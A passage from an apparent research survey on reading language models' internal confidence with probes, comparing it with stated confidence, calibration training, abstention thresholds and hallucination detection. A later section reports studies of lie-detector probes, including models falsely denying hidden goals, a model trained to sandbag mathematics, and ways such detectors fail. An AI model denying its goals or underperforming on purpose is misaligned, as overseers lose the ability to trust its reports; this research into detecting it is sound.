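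The stored signal may not measure correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the activations after an answer mainly reflected whether the model would later stand by that answer or abstain. The direction for that decision was nearly perpendicular to the direction for correctness.

### Detecting an error without being able to repair it

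Most evidence for a usable signal comes from short answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use a probe's signal to repair written mathematical reasoning, and four attempts failed.

A linear probe used the model's activations at the last token of a complete solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems after training on 100. When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. In one wrong solution, the model calculated how much milk 52 cows give in a week by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe gave a 93% probability of error.

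The 0.95 is among the best results. On new problems, the other four models tested scored between 0.72 and 0.85. A probe trained on the mathematics problems did little better than chance on a set of science questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55.

In a different set of 89 solutions, the activations at the end of the first step predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the complete solution, so most of the predictive information in that test was present by then. With so few solutions, the first-step figure has a wide confidence interval, from 0.63 to 0.84.

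A classifier based on word frequencies in the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues treat the gap of 0.20 as information that the model conceals. But the classifier wasn't given the problem itself, so some of the gap could come from information about how hard the problem is.

They partly ruled this out by having models solve each problem five times. On the 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B had both successes and failures, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, though on only 14 problems. The probe can detect something about a particular attempt in some models, but calling that "awareness" probably overstates it.

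The researchers then tried to use the signal in four ways. The first was to subtract the probe's direction while the model wrote:

h′ = h − α(h·w)w

where w has length 1. The component along w is multiplied by 1 − α, so α = 1 removes it and α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. The table shows how the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models changed under each intervention.

| Intervention | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
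|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction, α from 0.5 to 8 | From 53% to between 47% and 56% | From 60% to between 60% and 64% |
| Write 12 solutions and keep the one with the lowest error score | 62%, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote | 70%, against 72% and 75% |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | From 60% to 57% | From 70% to 67% |
| Blend in equal parts of the activations from a right solution | From 65% to 0% | From 33% to 7% |

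Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal errors but can't fix them. The practical result is convincing, but not all the tests support the causal claim. In one test, the probe was used to choose among 12 finished solutions to each problem, which can't show what caused those solutions. The test does show that the probe is poor at comparing attempts at the same problem, since about 90% of the problems had at least one correct solution to choose.

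In the revision test, accuracy rose by just one point even when the model revised only solutions that were wrong. A perfect error detector would therefore have helped very little, because the model rarely produced a better solution when told to look for mistakes.

Blending in activations from another solution made the output incoherent, but this may reflect the method more than the error signal. A vector from one solution also carries information about its wording and position, which may clash with the surrounding text. A milder version that only subtracted the error direction left the smaller model's accuracy at 65% and raised the larger model's from 33% to 47%. That gain is consistent with going from 5 to 7 right answers out of 15, which could easily be chance.

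### Steering before the model commits

Even an effective intervention may come too late. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls a partial solution recoverable if some continuation can still reach a correct answer, and estimates the chance of this by sampling continuations. If an error signal appears after the last recoverable step, continuing won't reach a correct answer, though the signal can justify starting again.

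*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of steering depends on this kind of timing. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B a problem about a book that sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and asked for the profit or loss if it sold for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model found the cost but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss". At that token, the 114th, its outcome distribution moved sharply from the right answer to "3% loss".

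To steer the model toward the right answer, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from 500 solutions that reached it and 500 that didn't. They added this vector to the model's activations from a chosen token onward and generated ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that reached the right answer minus the share that did so without steering. Success was fairly high when steering began before the word "loss" and close to zero when it began afterwards.

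Over the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach the target answer without steering, with both on logarithmic scales. The average over four problems was 0.64. Four problems are too few to establish a general rule, and Zur and colleagues chose them because the model was unsure of the answer. Steering earlier also affects more tokens, which would make it stronger whether or not the model had committed to an answer, but this wouldn't explain a sudden drop at one word.

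The vector in this experiment pointed toward an answer the researchers had chosen in advance. Yuan and colleagues' error direction had no such target. A signal that a solution is wrong doesn't specify the right one, so removing the signal does little to help the model find it.

### Using uncertainty to interpret a model

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution from the activations, using ten algebra problems. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual distributions. The best probe had an average divergence of 0.11, compared with 1.53 for giving every answer the same probability.

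To see how much of this came from the text alone, they ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B and trained probes on its activations, which gave a divergence of 0.19. If the true share of one of two possible answers is 70%, a divergence of 0.11 corresponds to predicting about 47% for that answer, and 0.19 to predicting about 40%. Probes on a different model that only read the text therefore achieved most of the improvement over equal probabilities. Llama's own activations added a smaller improvement, which might reflect its future choices, though Gemma could also just be worse at extracting information from the text.

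The researchers tested the probes on held-out tokens, but neighbouring tokens in a solution usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, so a probe could do well by identifying which part of a familiar text a token came from. A test on new problems would better show whether the probes can replace resampling.

Uncertainty can also help predict where other probes will work. Researchers often train a probe to test whether a model represents a concept, such as the year a historical figure died. If the probe fails, it's hard to tell whether the model lacks the information or stores it in a form the probe can't read. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, compared such failures with how much the model's answers varied.

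The study used six datasets of dates and locations and six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. For each person, artwork, news item or place, it asked each model for the date or location, typically 20 times, and computed the variance of the answers. It then sorted the items by variance, divided them into overlapping groups and trained a separate probe on each group to predict the true value from the activations.

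Probes were less accurate for groups of items where the model's answers varied more. The rank correlation between a group's average variance and its probe's accuracy was between −0.67 and −0.99, except for a few combinations where the answers varied too little to measure it. The groups share many items, which smooths the trend and makes the correlation look more certain than it is.

Wang and colleagues traced the answers back to the activations and found that uncertain answers depended on more features. A linear probe trained on limited data has more trouble fitting such a spread-out pattern. Missing knowledge could produce the same correlation between uncertainty and probe error more directly. If the model never learned when someone died, its answers will vary and its activations won't contain the year.

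Asking a model the same question several times is a quick check to run before labeling thousands of examples for a concept probe. The idea came from an attempt to predict the prices of fashion products, in which a probe found no usable pattern in a model's activations and GPT-4 gave very inconsistent prices when asked directly. Consistent answers are a less reliable sign that a probe will work, because they may be consistently wrong.

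## Comparing internal confidence with what the model says

A model's output can express certainty about an answer while a probe on its activations gives that answer a low probability of being correct. This happened with Yuan and colleagues' problem about the 52 cows. Software can flag such disagreements for a person to check, even when nobody knows the right answer. The comparison takes four steps.

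1. Read the probe. It should predict whether the answer is right, from a layer and token chosen in advance.
2. Ask the model how confident it is. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model a question and its earlier answer, then offered ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. The wording should stay fixed, because stated confidence depends on the prompt, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.
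3. Put both numbers on one scale. Calibrate each one separately on the same held-out answers.
4. Subtract the internal confidence from the stated confidence and examine the answers with the largest gaps.

Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with 85% confidence, and the probe gave that answer 66%. The right answer is Glasgow, so a user who believed the stated confidence would be misled by 19 points more than one who relied on the probe. But if only 66% of the held-out answers with a stated confidence of 85% were right, the corrected gap would be zero, because a reader who knew this could learn as much from the stated confidence as from the probe. The raw gap measures what users see, so it is worth computing alongside the corrected gap, which measures what the activations add.

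The corrected gap is less useful when a model always states nearly the same confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, found that the average stated confidence of eight open models was about 95% to 99%. If a model states 97% every time, the correction replaces each 97% with the model's overall accuracy, so flagging the largest gaps is the same as flagging the lowest probe scores.

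### A test on forecasting

Forecasting is a natural place to compare a model's internal confidence with its stated confidence, because users want a probability and events later show which forecasts were right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, made this comparison mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained further with reinforcement learning to predict news events. The model typically received a question and five news articles, and had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

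The researchers trained probes at all 36 layers and at several points in the reasoning. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. A covariance probe ranked them about equally well with better calibration, so the researchers used one at layer 21, late in the reasoning. For each pair of learned vectors l and r, it computes

average over tokens of (l·h)(r·h)

and classifies the results with a weighted sum. Such a probe can detect patterns that occur together. Suppose l·h and r·h are each 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest. Their separate averages are 0.5 whether or not they coincide, but the average product is 0.5 if they always coincide and 0 if they never do.

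The researchers also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models themselves.

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The forecasting model was overconfident mainly at the top of its range. Forecasts it stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Since its stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as the probe did, rescaling might remove most of this difference. Rescaling couldn't do that for the GLM models, because their probes also ranked forecasts better than their stated confidence did. Some of that advantage could come from reasoning that had already mentioned an answer or a probability.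 When the researchers removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the second lead was no longer clearly above zero.

On competition mathematics, one study compared a probe with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe ranked answers better than the best alternative (0.93 against 0.87), but the model's stated confidence, after rescaling, had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

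### Removing and adding evidence

The same study tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three runs of each prompt and measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond the usual variation between runs.

Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The researchers call this "stealth influence", but some of it may be noise. Suppose the stated probability typically varies by 10 percentage points between runs of the same prompt. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of 8 points, so the averages will differ by more than 5 points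 over half the time even if the article has no effect. Changes in the reasoning were also measured by wording, which could miss a change in the argument that uses mostly the same words.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in its reasoning on 81% of the questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 15%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%.

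Across both experiments, a probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. That figure includes the cases where the reasoning discussed the evidence openly. In the 107 comparisons where the reasoning didn't change, the two moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. The probe's score also moved less in these comparisons than in others with a similar change in the forecast (0.065 against 0.088).

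The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates the result. In these cases the probe agreed with the stated probability, but the explanation didn't change. Anyone who ran both prompts could see the forecast change without a probe, and the probe doesn't identify which article changed it. Random variation could also produce some of the agreement, since a run whose reasoning happens to be more confident would raise both numbers.

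The reasoning may omit causes partly because much of the forecast has already formed when the reasoning starts. The larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). The researchers decided when to skip reasoning based on how spread out the model's possible answers were beforehand.

### Why the two numbers disagree

A gap between a probe and a statement has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

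| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence is badly calibrated | Rescaling the statements closes the gap, including on new questions |
| The probe adds knowledge from its labels | Training the model's own output on the same labels works about as well |
| The model misreports what it has worked out | The model uses the internal signal for other purposes but states something else |

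*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to separate these possibilities. Earlier researchers had found that probes were slightly more accurate about facts than the models' own answers, and some compared this to deception. Liu and colleagues tested two now very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-option factual questions. They trained linear probes on the final layer, then sorted the cases where the probe and the model disagreed by how confident each was.

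In most disagreements between the probe and the model's output, at least one of them had low confidence. Often the output was confidently wrong while the probe had low confidence, which suggests that the probe was better calibrated rather than that it had more information. CREAK was the only dataset where the probe was often confidently right when the output was confidently wrong, and the probe also made many confident mistakes there. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, no better than guessing, so a poor prompt could account for much of the disagreement.

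Outputs also contained information that the probes lacked. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and its probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output was more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe was 1.7 points more accurate on the third dataset. Comparing a trained probe with the output of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned therefore favours the probe, because only the probe has learned from the labelled answers.

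In newer models, the problem goes beyond calibration. Kale found that probes improved the ranking of answers and cut calibration error nearly in half on factual recall and logic. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. A low cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own, so they also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets.

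Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. We would expect the same result if the probe had learned from its labels which problems are hard, and the model had never learned to connect difficulty with confidence. Cacioli provides more direct evidence of a faulty connection between the model's internal information and its stated confidence. After training models to state a probe's estimate, he copied activations at the token where they state their confidence. This transferred most of the effect of the training and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Copying activations from the middle of the question transferred none of the effect.

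Stated confidence may also measure something other than correctness. Kumaran found that it tracks whether a model will keep its answer. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model sounds, which correlates only moderately with how much its answers vary in meaning. Probes may have the same problem. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and tracked the probe's score after the user's next message. The score moved with whichever answer the model kept.

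Models seem to act on some internal confidence. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Eight of 11 models improved their team's score by more than chance on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. The highest correlation between a model's choice to answer and its earlier success was 0.32, and part of that could come from surface cues such as question length. Poor calibration and a weak link between the internal signal and what the model says can explain most of the evidence, and these experiments show little sign that models conceal doubt.

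### Training the statement to match the probe

If the activations contain a better estimate of whether an answer is correct than the model states, researchers can train the model to state that estimate. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, scored them with a probe, and replaced every confidence figure in the text with the probe's score. A second model discarded examples whose wording no longer matched the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. The researchers then used 10,000 examples to fine-tune the base version of the model that gave the answers. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-14B.

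| Stated confidence | Trivia, as in training | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Rescaled on trivia, no fine-tuning | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Fine-tuned on the model's actual accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The probe's score was a better training label than actual accuracy, which is surprising because accuracy over 20 samples is the more exact measure. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's score because it depends only on what the activations contain. Actual accuracy also varies for reasons that the activations don't reflect, which the model can only memorise for each training question.

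The fine-tuned model also inherits the probe's errors. Its stated confidence stayed high when it chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered. Xi and colleagues also found that the probe's probabilities didn't transfer to mathematics, but its ranking did.

Cacioli tried a similar method on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when he used the model's probabilities for the different confidence ratings instead of the rating it wrote.

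The training examples need to include questions that the model gets wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt with Gemma 3 4B that used only questions whose most common answer was right, so the confidence labels hardly varied. The method worked after the researchers added the 893 questions that the model usually got wrong, a change they hadn't planned in advance.

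Training a model to report its internal confidence can also change that confidence. In *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025), training Llama-3.2-3B to match its stated confidence to its internal confidence shifted the internal values too, from mostly 25–50% toward 50–100%. Once a model has learned to state a probe's score, its stated confidence will agree with the probe even where the probe is wrong. Users get a better confidence estimate, but an overseer no longer sees the disagreement that would have prompted a check.

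Miao and Ungar use steering instead of retraining. Their probe estimates the model's chance of success, and they add a confidence vector to the activations, scaled so that the model states that estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the method forces the stated confidence to match the probe's estimate, the result mainly shows that the probe was well calibrated. The method also requires access to the activations each time it is used.

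### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. *Rewarding Doubt*, a 2026 conference paper, adds a reward for the stated confidence p based on the logarithmic scoring rule. In its basic form, this is ln p if the answer is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is

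0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.7. Stating 0.95 instead lowers it from −0.61 to −0.93, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, reward agreement with a more detailed target. They sample several answers, measure how widely the answers' meanings are spread, and use Platt scaling to turn the spread into a probability of error, t. The model then sees one answer, reasons in text about how uncertain it is, and states its own probability of error, u. Its reward is

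1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target t is 0.30 and the model's stated confidence is 0.50, the reward is 0.80. Any stated confidence within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum reward of 0.95.

For Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, Jenane and colleagues' reward lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.07, while a reward based on the Brier score lowered it to 0.16. On school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data, the ECE was 0.03 with their reward, 0.33 with the Brier reward and 0.32 for the untrained model. Ranking was about the same for both rewards. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, and their target teaches the model to be confident in errors that it repeats, a weakness of any measure based on how much answers vary.

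Probes can supply the reward as well. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) uses estimates from a model's internal representations as feedback during training.

### Reasoning for longer before rating

A model may also give a better confidence rating if it reasons for longer first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning before using up a fixed token budget, they added "Wait" to make it continue. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%.

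On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (from 51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC of the model's confidence scores from 0.66 to 0.84. The reasoning seems to help by bringing up alternative answers. A second model that saw only this text could reconstruct similar confidence scores. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to read and must explore its possible answers first. They didn't examine activations, so their results don't establish this, and several groups have predicted whether a model will answer correctly from its activations at the end of the question alone. A model could have such a signal and still fail to use it without a long chain of thought.

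Miao and Ungar found that when a prompt asked a model both to solve a problem and to rate its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63, compared with +0.26 when the prompt asked only for the rating. The joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect therefore comes from being asked to do both tasks, not from reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the benefit of reasoning before rating.

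### Overconfident AI in safety research

Some people who work on AI safety argue that overconfidence could be dangerous even in an AI system with no harmful goals. If people rely on such a system to judge whether a more powerful successor is safe, a sincere but overconfident "yes" could lead to disaster. AI systems already do some of this kind of work. Silico, Goodfire's AI research agent, ran the forecasting study's experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the human authors reviewed the results.

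One objection is that any system capable enough to be dangerous would detect and correct its overconfidence after a few mistakes. Supporters reply that noticing a bias doesn't remove it. Many successful people are poorly calibrated, and correcting the fault might weaken a system's other abilities. Another objection is that overconfident systems will attempt plans that fail early, giving people some warning. That seems less reassuring for research advice, where a wrong conclusion may have no visible effect until someone acts on it.

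A third objection is that people often say "overconfident" when they mean "wrong", and that lowering every confidence estimate by the same amount would change few decisions. This seems right but incomplete. An overseer who can check only ten of a hundred claims needs to know which ten are weakest, so the ranking matters more than the average confidence. A probe could help with the ranking if it stayed accurate on research claims, which are much less familiar material than trivia.

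### Models that know the truth and say otherwise

A confidence probe isn't designed to detect lies. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but follows an instruction to answer "Sydney". A probe that reads the end of the question may give a high score, because the model can recall the fact. A probe that reads the answer might give a lower score, but this isn't guaranteed, because it was trained only on sincere attempts to answer.

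Lie detection needs different labels. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe trained on examples from questions about which country a city is in. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and instructed it to be honest or to lie. They then asked whether it had lied and trained the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks often didn't separate lying from not knowing, and that detectors often fail on new kinds of lie.

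Purpose-built probes can work well. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes separated politically motivated falsehoods from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. They also detected most models' false denials of hidden goals. The exception was a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63. That case is close to ordinary uncertainty, because an observer sees only wrong answers and has to work out whether the model can't solve the problems or is pretending it can't.

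Probes that score well on instructed lies may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. In a control described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted responses that contained no claim, and probes could still tell whether the model had been told to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures of earlier linear probes when models play characters with false beliefs. Lies may also have no common signal for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a system that looks up stored replies, some of them false, using a scrambled code for each question. Knowing the codes for some of the lies would not help anyone predict the others.

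### Questions that nobody can check

Even when the model answers sincerely, a probe's labels come from questions that people can check, so its accuracy on other questions is an extrapolation. Forecasting offers a partial test, because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its predictions, but people can check them later. When the researchers applied the forecasting probe to questions from other news sources, its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports and to 0.140 on questions based on Al Jazeera's coverage. The model's own statements were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.089 on sports and 0.178 on the Al Jazeera questions. But these were all short questions about news events. Some claims in safety research, such as the claim that a new system will behave well once it has real power, can't be checked until someone has already relied on them.

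## Abstaining, asking a person and retraining the model

A probability that an answer is right becomes useful once a system acts on it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k, and abstaining is worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then answering is worth on average

p − k(1 − p)

The expected value of answering is positive when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 3 and the system should answer only when p is above 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 9.

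Kalai and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to test design in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, or 3 points when t is 0.75. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that often abstains misses points when the penalty is low, and one that rarely abstains loses points when it is high, so no single model does best in both cases unless it is always right.

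### Adding a human reviewer

Suppose a person can check an answer at a cost of c, releasing it if it is right and withholding it if it is wrong. Review is then worth p − c. That is better than abstaining when p is above c, and better than answering directly when p is below

1 − c ÷ k

With k = 3 and c = 0.3, the system should abstain when its confidence is below 0.3, ask a person when it is between 0.3 and 0.9, and answer by itself when it is above 0.9. The threshold for answering alone rises from 0.75 to 0.9 because asking a person is a safer alternative. If c is greater than k ÷ (1 + k), which is 0.75 here, the system should never ask for review.

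Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the wrong answers, review is worth p − 0.3 − 0.6(1 − p), and the range of p in which review is the best choice shrinks to between 0.56 and 0.88. If they make no mistakes and can also supply the right answer, review is worth 1 − c whatever p is. The system should then never abstain, and should answer alone only when p is above 1 − c ÷ (1 + k), or 0.925.

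All these thresholds are correct only if the probe is calibrated. Suppose its scores are 0.2 too high. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.80 and pass the 0.75 threshold used without a reviewer, although giving it is worth −0.6 on average. The table shows the effect when there is a reviewer and the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.9.

| Scores | Score | True probability | What the system does | Best choice | Loss |
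|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too high | 0.92 | 0.72 | Answers (−0.12) | Review (0.42) | 0.54 |
| 0.2 too high | 0.35 | 0.15 | Asks for review (−0.15) | Abstain (0) | 0.15 |
| 0.2 too low | 0.78 | 0.98 | Asks for review (0.68) | Answer (0.92) | 0.24 |
| 0.2 too low | 0.25 | 0.45 | Abstains (0) | Review (0.15) | 0.15 |

Overconfidence does the most harm near the upper threshold, where unchecked errors reach users, while near the lower threshold it only wastes reviewers' time. An operator with enough labelled answers can avoid the problem by choosing the two thresholds that give the highest total value on those answers. This requires a good ranking but not calibrated probabilities. The thresholds must be refitted when the questions change, just as probabilities must be recalibrated.

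### How often leading models guess

Language models could decline to answer without any outside rule, but many still guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

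In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The trend isn't steady, because in September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the benchmark.

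A low rate doesn't make a model useful. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to k = 1. When the benchmark was launched, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder version.

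Fable 5.2 gets that score despite guessing often. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 means it answers about 12% incorrectly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only 58% right but about 4% wrong, for a net score of 54. With k = 3, the two models would be about level. With k = 9, Fable 5.2 would drop to about −29, while Carbon would stay near 20. Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for an error, although either might behave differently if the prompt stated that penalty.

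Training can encourage models to abstain, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a reward with a fixed penalty also fixes how much risk the model takes. A model trained with a penalty of k = 1 learns to answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, which is too low a threshold for a user who needs 90% certainty. An earlier attempt to train models on confidence targets stated in the prompt did not make their behaviour vary with the target, and the 2026 paper proposes a new training method to do so. A probe with a separate threshold is simpler, because the operator can change k without retraining anything.

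### When a model answers anyway

Experiments on "abstention geometry" in 2026 tested whether Llama 3.1 8B declines to answer the questions that its activations mark as unanswerable. They used 3,369 questions from the SelfAware dataset. About 2,340 came from existing question sets and have known answers. The rest have no known answer, for example because they are subjective, hypothetical or about the future.

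Linear probes read the activations at the last token of each question. By layer 15 of 32, a probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%). Yet the model declined only 24% of the unanswerable questions. Probes trained to predict whether it would correctly decline reached 74.1% at best.

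In the experiments, the signal that a question was unanswerable was slightly stronger, on average, for the unanswerable questions the model answered than for those it declined. On a line from "unanswerable" to "answerable", the questions it answered had an average position of −1.82, and those it declined averaged −1.47. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is small but too large to be chance with this many questions. A weak signal therefore does not explain why the model answered. The difference may reflect the type of question, since a plainly subjective question is easy to recognise as having no factual answer but also invites an opinion.

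The 97.4% probably overstates how well the model's activations represent answerability. The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, so a probe could separate them partly by their style, and there was no text classifier for comparison. A question labelled "answerable" also isn't necessarily one that this model can answer correctly. Llama declined 27% of the answerable questions, a slightly higher share than of the unanswerable ones, and some of those refusals may have been sensible. Nobody tested whether changing the activations along the answerability direction makes the model decline more often.

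By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that steering Gemma's confidence had a large effect on how often it abstained. The two results are compatible, because confidence in a particular answer is different from whether the question has an answer at all. A model might use its confidence to decide whether to reply and largely ignore whether the question is answerable. In either case, developers can use an outside rule to decide when to abstain, as Patel and colleagues did with three sparse features.

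### Detecting invented names and dates

Refusing to answer a whole question is a crude response when a long answer contains one invented citation. Obeso and colleagues used probes that score every token, so software can react where the problem appears.

The labels cover long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and published references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. Its labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases. In a test with 904 errors planted in passages based on Wikipedia, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes were therefore trained and tested on noisy labels.

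A marked phrase is often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. The researchers handled this by combining two losses:

(1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss on the highest-scoring token in each marked phrase)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first, but by the end it has to give only one token in each invented phrase a high score.

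The researchers also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's layers. The adapters improve detection but alter the model, so the researchers penalised changes to its output. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Neither the medical answers nor the mathematics appeared in the training data.

| Test material | Best output-based score | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
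|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

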